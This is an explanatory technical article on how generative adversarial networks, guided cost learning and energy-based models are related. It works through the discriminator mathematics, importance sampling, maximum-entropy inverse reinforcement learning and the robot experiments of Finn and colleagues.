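# The equivalence between generative adversarial networks, guided cost learning and energy-based models

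## Adversarial training, energy-based models and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to imitate a dataset by competing with a classifier. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an expert's goals from the expert's behaviour. *A connection between generative adversarial networks, inverse reinforcement learning, and energy-based models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) shows that training a GAN is the same computation as one form of inverse reinforcement learning when the classifier is built from a learned cost and the generator's own probability density. The same construction can be used to train energy-based models, a wide family of probability models that includes this form of inverse reinforcement learning.

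All three frameworks fit a probability distribution to examples, but they differ in what they produce. A GAN produces samples without a density, while an energy-based model gives a density, up to an unknown constant, but no samples. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to recover the cost function that explains the examples, and uses samples only to help find it.

### Generative adversarial networks

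GANs date from 2014, when Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks together. The generator turns random noise z into a sample x = G(z). Feeding it many values of z produces a distribution over samples; write q for the density of that distribution and p for the density of the real data. The discriminator D takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the data and not from the generator. Its loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of a two-class classifier that sees as many real samples as generated ones:

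$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log(1-D(x))]$$

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple closed form. Suppose D can take any value at each point x independently of its value elsewhere. Then the point x contributes

$$-p(x)\log D(x) - q(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p/D = q/(1−D), and so

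$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Where real data are three times as dense as generated samples, the optimal discriminator D* outputs 0.75. Its log-odds, log D* − log(1 − D*), equal log p(x) − log q(x), where p is the data density and q is the generator's density. A classifier trained only to distinguish real from generated samples therefore also estimates the ratio of the two densities, even though neither has an explicit formula. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) identifies this as the key approximation that separates GANs from other deep generative models, and notes that it fails through overfitting and underfitting, as supervised learning does. The derivation also assumes that both densities are nonzero everywhere. Training does not determine D's output at points that neither distribution produces.

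The generator's loss has several versions. In the original minimax game, the generator minimises the average of log(1 − D) over its own samples, which directly opposes the discriminator's objective. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against an optimal discriminator, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The game's optimum is therefore q = p, with D equal to one half everywhere.

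In practice the minimax loss often gives the generator too little to learn from. Early in training the fakes are easy to spot, D is close to 0 on all of them, and log(1 − D) is almost flat there. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested maximising log D instead, which leaves the fixed point where it was and gives a much stronger gradient at the start. Finn and colleagues use the sum of the two losses:

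$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x)) - \log D(x)]$$

The expression in brackets is just the discriminator's log-odds with the sign reversed. How the three losses differ is easiest to see from their slopes with respect to those log-odds, for a fake that the discriminator rejects (D = 0.01) and for one that it accepts (D = 0.99):

| The generator minimises | Slope | At D = 0.01 | At D = 0.99 |
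|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 − D) | −D | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| −log D | −(1 − D) | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| log(1 − D) − log D | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The summed loss has a gradient of the same size for every sample, measured with respect to the discriminator's logit. When the discriminator is optimal, the loss equals the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over generated samples, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p. The 2016 proof depends on this choice because a loss that is linear in log q and log p allows the parts of the discriminator to be split into separate terms.

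A proof that two methods share the same losses and gradients does not guarantee that either one converges. The 2014 convergence proof assumes that training updates the densities themselves, but in practice it updates the weights of neural networks. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the game is then nonconvex for one player and nonconcave for the other, and the classical guarantees no longer hold. Goodfellow's tutorial gives a simple example in which one player chooses x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is at zero, but if both players follow their gradients in infinitesimal steps, they circle it forever at a constant distance.

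A GAN's generator usually has no explicit density, so it can produce a face but provides no way to compute how probable that face was. Goodfellow and colleagues list this among the main disadvantages of their method.

### Energy-based models

An energy-based model starts from the density and leaves the sampling for later. It assigns each possible sample x a number E(x), the energy, and converts energies to probabilities with the formula that physicists know as the Boltzmann distribution:

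$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{\exp(-E_\theta(x))}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \int \exp(-E_\theta(x))\,dx$$

Low energy means high probability, and θ stands for the parameters of the energy function, typically the weights of a neural network. The normaliser Z, or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Dai and Du (2026) point out in their tutorial *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the energy alone fixes the density up to a constant factor. We can therefore compare two samples without computing Z, which cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. The designer can also use almost any function as the energy, provided Z is finite, without first breaking the distribution into factors that are easy to sample.

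The partition function Z is hard to compute because it sums a term for every possible sample. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible samples.

Z depends on θ, so anyone who fits the model has to deal with it. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model, minimises the average of −log p_θ(x) over the data, which is the average energy of the data plus log Z. The derivative of the first part is straightforward. For the second,

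$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta = \frac{1}{Z_\theta}\int \exp(-E_\theta(x))\,(-\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x))\,dx = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)]$$

so the intractable integral has turned into an average over the model's own distribution. The full gradient of the loss is a data average minus a model average:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)]$$

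A step of gradient descent lowers the energy of real samples and raises the energy of samples to which the model currently assigns high probability. If the average energy gradient is the same over real samples and model samples, the parameters do not change. Without the term that raises energy, the network could reduce its loss by lowering the energy of all inputs, without learning anything about the data.

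The first average needs only a batch from the dataset, but the second needs samples from p_θ, and the Boltzmann formula doesn't provide a way to draw them. The traditional method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some state and repeatedly proposes a change, accepting or rejecting it according to the difference in energy. This is possible because Z cancels from the acceptance rule. However, a chain can need many steps before its states resemble draws from p_θ, consecutive states are similar to each other, and every update to θ changes the distribution the chain must sample from.

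Dai and Du describe a second method, in which another model is trained as a sampler. After this initial training, each new sample takes a single pass through a network. The samples are biased, however, because the sampler only approximates p_θ and tends to miss some of its modes, the separate regions of high probability. A sampler trained to follow a changing energy function is much like a GAN's generator.

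### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a known reward, or equivalently a cost, and searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that performs well under it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem of finding the reward that a given optimal behaviour optimises.

In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Finn gives two objections to the seemingly simpler approach of copying the expert's actions directly. Copying involves no reasoning about what the actions lead to, and the expert may have a different body, so that a human arm's movements are of limited use to a robot arm with fewer joints. A cost could still apply to a different body, but writing one by hand is often hard. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*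 that even inserting a peg using camera images requires a far from trivial reward.

The data in this problem are demonstrations. Each is a trajectory, written τ, the sequence of states and actions in one episode:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$$

For a robot arm putting a plate in a rack, the states might include the joint angles and the plate's position, and the actions might be the motor commands. The cost of a trajectory, c(τ), is usually the sum of the costs of its steps.

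The cost c is hard to infer from demonstrations for two reasons. First, many costs explain the same behaviour. A cost of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Some differences between costs are harmless, such as doubling every cost, which doesn't change the best policy. Others do change it, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited, as Gleave and Toyer observe. Second, real experts make mistakes, so a method that assumes perfect optimality may find no sensible cost that fits.

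Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2008, met both difficulties with a probability model of the expert. The principle of maximum entropy says that, of all the distributions that agree with the data on some chosen statistics, one should take the distribution with the highest entropy, the one that assumes least beyond them. The statistics might be the average time spent near an obstacle or the average force used. Solving this constrained problem gives an exponential formula in which the cost is a weighted sum of the statistics. The same formula also makes sense as a likelihood to maximise, and then a neural network can replace the weighted sum:

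$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))}{Z_\theta}$$

Maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) inverse reinforcement learning uses this model. Trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost multiplies a trajectory's probability by 1/e, or about 0.37. Clumsy demonstrations are therefore unlikely but not impossible, so the model can still be fitted to data that contains them. The formula suits deterministic environments, where an action has only one possible outcome. Random environments require causal entropy, a variant that counts only the randomness in the expert's choices.

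The formula is the Boltzmann distribution in different notation, so MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning is an energy-based model whose samples are trajectories and whose energy is the cost. Finn's slides label it an "energy-based model for behavior". Everything about energy-based models also applies to MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning, including the gradient, which is the average of ∇c over the demonstrations minus its average over trajectories drawn from the model.

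The partition function Z is, if anything, harder to compute here, because it covers every trajectory that the environment allows. Sampling from p_θ requires a policy that does well under the current cost, and finding one is a reinforcement learning problem. According to Gleave and Toyer, computing Z amounts to solving such a problem to optimality, with a bonus for randomness. The cost changes at each update, so an exact method would have to solve a new problem every time. Guided cost learning, published by Finn, Levine and Abbeel earlier in 2016, avoids this by improving one policy alongside the cost and correcting statistically for the policy's shortcomings.

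### Importance sampling

The correction is importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to estimate a quantity that belongs to another. Take a distribution q that is easy to sample and whose density one can evaluate. Multiplying and dividing by q(τ) inside the sum that defines Z gives

$$Z = \sum_\tau \exp(-c(\tau)) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{\exp(-c(\tau))}{q(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{\exp(-c(\tau))}{q(\tau)}\right]$$

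so Z is the average of a ratio over samples from q.

Suppose a robot has exactly three routes to its goal, A, B and C, with costs c of 0, 0.69 and 1.39. The values of exp(−c) are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so their sum Z is 1.75 and the routes have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Now suppose the sum can't be computed directly, and Z must be estimated using a policy that takes each route a third of the time. Dividing each value of exp(−c) by 1/3 gives 3, 1.5 and 0.75, which average to 1.75, the value of Z.

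Using the same ratios as weights gives averages under the model. If the routes take 7, 14 and 21 steps, the policy's average is 14. The weighted average is (3 × 7 + 1.5 × 14 + 0.75 × 21) / (3 + 1.5 + 0.75) = 11, which is the average under the model. In the likelihood gradient, the quantity averaged is ∇c instead of the number of steps.

These estimates are right on average over many draws, but an individual estimate can be far off. Suppose the policy takes route A only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between B and C. The ratios for A, B and C become 100, about 1.01 and about 0.51, and their expected value is still 1.75. But in twenty draws there is an 82% chance that A never comes up, and the estimate of Z is then about 0.76, less than half the true value. If A comes up once, the estimate is about 5.7. If the policy already follows the model's probabilities, every draw produces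 a ratio of 1.75, so one sample is enough to find Z. The sampler therefore has to stay close to p_θ, though it doesn't have to match it exactly.

GAN researchers had met the same problem in another form. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes a generator loss that weights each generated sample by the discriminator's estimate of p/q, which makes generator training equivalent to maximum likelihood if the discriminator is optimal. With this loss, nearly all of the gradient comes from the few samples that look most real, and the resulting noise may be one reason the cruder log D loss works better in practice.

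Importance sampling requires that the sampler give some probability to every trajectory the model can produce, and that q(τ) be computable for each sample. An ordinary GAN generator does not provide a way to compute q(τ).

### The 2016 paper

Finn's slides match terms across the two fields, pairing trajectory with sample, policy with generator, and reward with discriminator. The last pairing is not quite right, because a cost describes behaviour regardless of who produced it, while the optimal discriminator p/(p + q) also depends on the generator's density q. Once the generator matches the data, this discriminator is one half everywhere, so the cost cannot be recovered from it. Finn and colleagues fixed this by giving the discriminator q as a known quantity, so the network has to learn only the cost and its normaliser.

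Chelsea Finn, Paul Christiano, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine wrote the paper, which is dated 11 November 2016 on OpenAI's publication page. It contains derivations and a discussion of related methods but no experiments, so any practical advantage of the new discriminator was then a conjecture.

Finn and colleagues wanted researchers in all three fields to borrow from one another, especially to make training more stable and scalable. For generative modelling, they proposed adversarial training of generators that can compute their own densities, such as autoregressive models, which build a sample piece by piece and assign a probability to each piece. They thought this might make training more stable and extend it to discrete data such as language, where GANs struggled because the generator's gradient has to pass through the sample. They also took the record of inverse reinforcement learning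 as evidence that adversarial training can improve samples even when the exact density is available and maximum likelihood might seem enough. They thought imitation learning could use the tricks GAN researchers had collected for stabilising a two-level optimisation. For energy-based modelling, a trained sampler could reduce some of the computation that Markov chains require.

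## Guided cost learning

Estimating the partition function Z by importance sampling requires a sampling distribution close to the model's, which changes whenever the cost does. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore draws samples from a policy and keeps training that policy on the latest cost. Earlier methods mostly collected their samples once, before learning began.

### Earlier sample-based methods

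Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a baseline policy, which produces trajectories with probability Q(τ). They look for the distribution that stays as close as possible to Q in KL divergence while matching the demonstrations, within a tolerance, on a set of hand-chosen features f. The solution is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,Q(\tau)\exp\Big(\sum_i \theta_i f_i(\tau)\Big)$$

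The weighted sum of features is a reward, the negative of the cost. If Q is uniform over trajectories, this reduces to the MaxEnt formula. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents the two methods within a single framework.

To fit the weights θ, Boularias and colleagues run some policy π and reweight its trajectories. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so they cancel from the importance weight. The weight is then the ratio of the baseline's action probabilities to π's, times the exponential of the reward, and it can be computed without a model of the environment.

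The policy π can be very crude. On a simulated 50-by-50 grid where moves failed 30% of the time, the method learned a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and ten trajectories of uniformly random actions.

Random actions work much less well for a robot arm with seven joints, because random torques almost never put a peg in a hole. Nearly every sample then has a high cost, and the few better ones largely determine the estimate. Shkurti warns in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)* that in high dimensions a single weight may dominate all the others.

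Path integral inverse reinforcement learning keeps its samples near the demonstrations instead. Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, assume only that each demonstration is the best trajectory in its neighbourhood. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson, in *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*, applied the method by generating random variations on each demonstration, assuming that every variation was worse than the original, and solving for the feature weights that best separated the two. The optimisation is convex, so it cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum. But the variations provide no information about the cost of trajectories quite different from the demonstrations.

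Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) had already used a form of adaptive sampling in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*. They began with 50 trajectories scattered around one demonstration by a simulated point mass. After each fit, they computed the best trajectory under the current cost and added it to the set. However, each round added only one trajectory and required solving a complete optimal control problem. Their formula also gave the trajectories no importance weights, as if all of them had come from a uniform distribution.

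### The algorithm

Finn, Levine and Abbeel start with a random policy or with one that roughly tracks the average demonstration. They then repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy q and record a few trajectories. In the simulated experiments they recorded five per round.
2. Add these trajectories to a pool that also holds the samples from all earlier rounds.
3. Update the cost by gradient descent, using the demonstrations and the pool.
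4. Improve the policy on the new cost, using only the latest trajectories.

Guided cost learning produces both a cost function and a policy. It updates the cost function inside the policy search loop and uses each trajectory both to estimate the partition function Z and to improve the policy. This saves considerable time on a physical robot, where each trajectory is slow to collect.

The cost update minimises the negative log-likelihood of N demonstrations, with the estimate of Z computed from M samples:

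$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here i runs over demonstrations and j over samples. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta c_\theta(\tau_i) - \frac{\sum_j w_j \nabla_\theta c_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Guided cost learning uses the usual likelihood gradient but replaces the model average with a weighted average over the policy's samples. The derivation doesn't require the cost to be linear in its features, so the cost can be a neural network.

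In the earlier example of the robot with three routes, the current costs give A, B and C probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the cost of each route is a separate parameter, the gradient for each route is its share of the demonstrations minus its weighted share of the samples. When the expert takes A half of the time and B the other half, the gradient is −0.07 for A, 0.21 for B and −0.14 for C. A descent step therefore lowers the cost of B and raises the cost of C. It also slightly raises the cost of A, even though the expert takes A half of the time, because the model gives A a higher probability of 4/7.

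### Training the policy as a sampler

When q(τ) is proportional to exp(−c(τ)), the weights w are all equal and the estimate of Z is exact. The best sampler for a given cost is therefore the MaxEnt model of that cost, which gives even high-cost trajectories some probability.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would minimise the expected cost and nothing else, which favours a policy that repeats the cheapest trajectory. Finn and colleagues subtract the policy's entropy H(q) from the objective. The effect follows from writing out the KL divergence from q to the model:

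$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}[c_\theta(\tau)] - H(q) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) - \log Z_\theta$$

Because log Z does not depend on the policy, minimising cost minus entropy is the same as minimising the divergence from the model. If the policy class is flexible enough, the minimum is at q = p_θ.

The policies in the paper have limited flexibility. At each time step, the action is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise, so the distribution over trajectories is also Gaussian, whereas a neural network cost generally defines a non-Gaussian one. Some mismatch therefore remains even after long training, and the importance weights have to correct for it.

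The procedure for improving the policy comes from earlier work by Levine and Abbeel. It fits a linear model of the robot's movement to the latest trajectories, with a separate regression for each time step. It then applies the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for computing the best linear policy when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. The linear model is only accurate near the trajectories it was fitted to, so the procedure also limits the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. In guided cost learning, this limit also keeps the policy from changing too much to suit an early estimate of the cost, which may be badly wrong.

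### Weights for a mixed pool

The pool holds trajectories from every policy so far, so no single q describes where they came from. Finn and colleagues divide by the average density over all k policies, which they call a fusion distribution. The weight of a sample becomes z exp(−c), where

$$z_j = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\kappa=1}^{k} q_\kappa(\tau_j)\right]^{-1}$$

If each policy contributed the same number of samples, the pool as a whole is a sample from this average, and the estimate of Z is still right on average.

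The average also prevents some extreme weights. Suppose an early policy took route A 1% of the time and a later one takes it half the time. If the early policy produced a trajectory along A, using only that policy's density would give the trajectory a weight of 100. Using the average density, 25.5%, gives a weight of about 3.9. A trajectory gets a very large weight only if it has a low cost and *every* policy in the pool was unlikely to produce it.

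Finn and colleagues also add the demonstrations to the pool of samples. They compute each gradient from a small random batch of demonstrations and samples, and without the demonstrations among the samples, the loss "can become unbounded and frequently does in practice". For example, suppose the only demonstration in a batch follows route A, and the only samples follow routes B and C. Raising the costs of B and C by one unit each lowers the loss by exactly one unit. The network can keep raising these costs, so it can lower the loss without limit just by distinguishing the demonstration from the samples.

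If the samples also include the demonstration τ*, the sum inside the logarithm contains the term z* exp(−c(τ*)), so the logarithm is at least −c(τ*) + log(z*/M). Adding the demonstration's cost c(τ*) cancels the −c(τ*), so the loss cannot fall below log(z*/M), whatever costs the network outputs.

Computing z* requires the density of the expert's behaviour, which is unknown. Finn and colleagues approximate it with a single Gaussian over trajectories that has the mean and variance of the demonstrations. This is reasonable if the demonstrations are small variations on one movement. It would fit poorly if the expert sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, because the Gaussian's mean would then run through the obstacle.

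### The cost network and its regularisers

The cost of a single step has two parts. A network turns the state into a set of features y, and the cost is a squared linear function of these features plus a penalty on the size of the motor torques:

$$c_\theta(s_t,a_t) = \|A y_t + b\|^2 + w_a\|a_t\|^2$$

The networks were small, with between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters in the simulated tasks. The same ICML reviewer was disappointed by the word "deep" in the paper's subtitle and pointed out that results with two hidden layers are little evidence of whether the gradient works for larger networks. Even so, 16,000 parameters are a lot to determine from twenty or thirty demonstrations, and many different cost functions will fit the same demonstrations.

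Finn and colleagues add two penalties to narrow the choice. One discourages the cost from changing abruptly along a trajectory. It squares the difference between one step's change in cost and the next step's change:

$$g_{\mathrm{lcr}}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[(c_\theta(s_{t+1}) - c_\theta(s_t)) - (c_\theta(s_t) - c_\theta(s_{t-1}))\big]^2$$

The other applies to demonstrations of tasks that consist of reaching a goal, where a good demonstration should make steady progress:

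$$g_{\mathrm{mono}}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[\max(0,\; c_\theta(s_t) - c_\theta(s_{t-1}) - 1)\big]^2$$

Finn and colleagues describe this penalty as encouraging the cost to fall at every step, but the formula as printed penalises only a rise of more than one unit in a step.

In simulated reaching and peg insertion, the smoothness penalty improved the results in all four settings tested, and without it the robot failed to insert the peg. The progress penalty helped in three of the four. Neither penalty follows from the likelihood, so the learned costs depend partly on the penalties' assumptions about the form of the cost.

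### Experiments

The simplest test checks whether the algorithm recovers a distribution that the experimenters already know. Finn and colleagues generated 40 demonstrations of a point mass travelling to the origin, from four known Gaussian distributions with different starting positions. They measured the KL divergence between the learned trajectories and the true distribution, summed over 100 time steps:

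| Version of the algorithm | KL divergence | Spread of the learned trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| True densities for the demonstrations | 230.66 | Close to the true spread |
| Gaussian estimate of those densities | 272.71 | Close to the true spread |
| No entropy term for the policy | 726.28 | Almost none |
| No importance weights | 9145.35 | Far too large |

A perfect match would score zero, so even the best version is only approximate. The Gaussian estimate does little harm here, though the demonstrations in this test were Gaussian from any given start. Both weakened versions found roughly the right average path but got the variation around it wrong. Removing the weights did far more damage by this measure, partly because the KL divergence from the learned distribution to the true one grows slowly as the learned distribution becomes too narrow and quickly as it becomes too wide. The result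 is still evidence against the earlier practice of leaving the weights out.

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy and path integral inverse reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks: steering around obstacles in two dimensions, reaching with a three-jointed arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-jointed arm. They used neural network cost functions for all three methods, and tested the older two with samples from either a random policy or one fitted to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning did better overall. Giving the older methods more samples generally didn't help, because the extra samples came from the same distribution.

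The remaining experiments used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which set the torques of one seven-jointed arm 20 times a second for five seconds. People demonstrated each task by moving the arm by hand. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a given slot of a dish rack. Finn and colleagues had first tried writing a cost for this task themselves, but the resulting movement was so forceful that it cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another. The cost had to use features that a separate network had learned from camera images, because only these features gave the target cup's position.

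For the dish task, success meant an unbroken plate in the right slot. For pouring, the experimenters put 15 almonds in the cup and counted the share that landed in the target, averaged over two target positions. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the better of the two older methods in simulation, served as the comparison:

| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | GCL, policy trained with the cost | GCL, new policy trained on the finished cost |
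|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The affine cost applies the same formula directly to the state, without a network. Its failure at pouring suggests the task needs a more expressive cost. The sample counts were modest, at 90 trajectories for the dish task and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions, compared with 100 and 150 for relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

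Another ICML reviewer had asked whether policy learning was necessary, or whether the older methods could just be given a nonlinear cost. The 0% and 10% in the table are fairly direct evidence that a nonlinear cost was not enough, because relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning had the same network and regularisers. The percentages are rough, since there were only two tasks and two cup positions, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

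### A policy that worked with a cost that did not transfer

The most interesting comparison in the table is between two results for guided cost learning with a neural network cost, 84.7% and 34%. The experimenters got 84.7% by running the whole algorithm with the target cup in its new position and using the resulting policy. They got 34% by training a new policy from scratch on a fixed cost that the algorithm had already learned.

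The likelihood gradient accounts for much of this, because it adjusts the cost only on demonstrations and on trajectories in the pool. Everywhere else, the network extrapolates. A new policy that starts from scratch passes through states that neither the expert nor the earlier policies visited, and if the cost happens to be wrongly low there, the policy will settle there. A fixed cost leaves this error in place, whereas during cost learning the policy's samples from that region enter the pool with large weights, and the next update raises the cost there.

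Finn and colleagues call the learned costs "local" and also hypothesize that training on a new cup position provides information about variation in the task that the demonstrations only partly cover. The dish task shows that transfer is possible, since new policies trained on the finished cost succeeded every time at different positions in the rack. The input to that cost was the gripper's pose *relative to the target*, so the inputs for a new slot were similar to those for an old one. In the pouring task, the cost had to extract the target's position from visual features.

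This result is awkward for a method whose stated aim is to recover a cost. The ICML reviewer who questioned policy learning also asked for a scientific justification for the claim that the policy can succeed where the cost fails, and asked whether the claim would hold on other problems. The published paper gives the hypothesis and leaves further study to future work. For difficult tasks, it recommends keeping the policy and discarding the cost, much as GAN users keep the generator and discard the discriminator. Guided cost learning then becomes a method for imitating demonstrations.

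## A discriminator built from a cost and the generator's density

An ordinary discriminator can't supply a cost at the end of training, because by then it outputs one half for every sample. In their paper on the equivalence, Finn and colleagues give the discriminator a form that still contains a usable cost at that point.

### The construction

The construction starts from the optimal discriminator for a fixed generator, p/(p + q). An ordinary network has to learn this whole expression from examples. But if we can compute the generator's density q(τ), only the data density p(τ) is unknown, and a learned model p_θ can take its place. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe q in this formula as a precomputed value that is "filled in". MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning already supplies a model for p, the Boltzmann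 distribution over trajectories. Substituting it gives the structured discriminator:

$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)+q(\tau)}, \qquad p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))}{Z}$$

The formula looks unlike a normal classifier, but its log-odds are simple. Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the shared denominator and leaves the ratio of the model's density to the generator's, so

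$$\log\frac{D_\theta(\tau)}{1-D_\theta(\tau)} = -c_\theta(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau)$$

A two-class classifier usually ends in a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which turns log-odds u into a probability. The structured discriminator is such a classifier in which the network outputs −c, the trainable bias is −log Z, and log q is subtracted before the sigmoid. Since q doesn't depend on θ, log q is a fixed number for each sample while the discriminator trains.

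Finn and colleagues mistakenly call the bias log Z, though their own formula for D gives −log Z. They make a similar sign error in their version for energy-based models, where they print the input to the sigmoid as E − log q. Since probability is proportional to exp(−E), the input should be −E − log q.

Training adjusts Z as a parameter of the discriminator, which avoids computing the sum over all trajectories. The idea comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which fits an unnormalised model by training a classifier to tell data from samples of a fixed distribution with a known density. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, add a free parameter equal to ln(1/Z), which confirms the sign of the bias. They point out that maximum likelihood can't fit the normaliser this way, because increasing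 the parameter raises the model's density at every data point, so the likelihood grows without limit. In a classifier, a larger bias also raises D on the generated samples, which the loss penalises. The tutorial *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) notes that contrastive divergence and score matching, two other ways of fitting energy-based models, don't provide the normalising constant.

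The discriminator depends on c and log Z only through their sum. Adding 5 to every cost and subtracting 5 from log Z changes nothing, so the data determine the cost only up to a constant. This constant doesn't affect comparisons between trajectories because it shifts all their costs equally. Fu and colleagues leave out Z and learn a single function f in place of −c − log Z.

### The best cost does not depend on the generator

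With enough data and a flexible enough cost, the discriminator's loss is lowest when D_θ equals the optimal p/(p + q). Their log-odds are then equal too, so log p_θ − log q = log p − log q. The generator's density cancels, and the best cost satisfies

$$c(\tau) + \log Z = -\log p(\tau)$$

whatever the generator is doing. Finn and colleagues write that the optimal discriminator is "completely independent of the generator". Strictly, D's output still changes with q, and it is the learned part inside D that doesn't.

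Gutmann and Hyvärinen had already proved the corresponding result for a fixed noise distribution. If the noise has nonzero density wherever the data do, their objective has a single optimum, at the log density of the data. The model's total probability equals one at that optimum, even though the proof doesn't constrain it. Finn and colleagues add a noise distribution that is itself being trained. Goodfellow (2014) observed in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models* that noise-contrastive estimation learns a model inside the discriminator, while a GAN learns its model in the generator. Pairing a structured discriminator with a trained generator produces a model in each.

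Suppose there are only three possible trajectories, and the expert follows them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the best discriminator against three generators, with each group of three numbers in the same order:

| Generator's probabilities | Best D | Log-odds of D | Best c + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.167 | 1.10, 0, −1.61 | 0.51, 1.20, 2.30 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.545, 0.5, 0.333 | 0.18, 0, −0.69 | 0.51, 1.20, 2.30 |
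| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.51, 1.20, 2.30 |

When the generator moves from the first row to the second, an unrestricted discriminator has to relearn its log-odds for two of the three trajectories, although the expert hasn't changed. Until it does, it gives the generator out-of-date feedback. Goodfellow and colleagues list this among the main disadvantages of GANs, and warn that a generator trained for too long against the same discriminator can collapse many noise inputs onto the same output. The structured discriminator needs no retraining here. For the first trajectory, the cost learned against the old generator gives the correct log-odds against the new one, −0.51 − log 0.5 = 0.18.

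In the last row, the generator has matched the expert and both kinds of discriminator output one half. The log-odds of the unrestricted discriminator are then zero everywhere, which is why Fu and colleagues consider the unrestricted discriminator of generative adversarial imitation learning unsuitable as a reward. The log-odds of the structured discriminator are also zero, but they are computed by subtracting log q from −(c + log Z), so one can read off the cost c before the subtraction.

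Someone who knew q could also obtain log p by adding log q to the log-odds of an unrestricted discriminator. In the last row, though, the log-odds are zero, so the sum would be log q and the resulting cost would be only as good as the generator.

### Limits of the independence

For q to cancel, the generator must give some probability to everything the expert does. If the generator never produced the third trajectory, q would be zero there and D would equal 1 for any finite cost, so the loss would provide no information about what that cost should be.

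The cost function must also be flexible enough to represent the expert's distribution. Suppose the network receives the same inputs for the first two trajectories, so it must give them equal costs. Minimising the loss then gives both a c + log Z of 0.84 with the first generator and 0.75 with the second. The results differ because no single value fits both trajectories, and the generator's probabilities determine how much each error adds to the loss. The fitted Z may also differ from the true partition function. Learned cost networks are never perfectly flexible, so in practice the fitted cost is only approximately independent of the generator.

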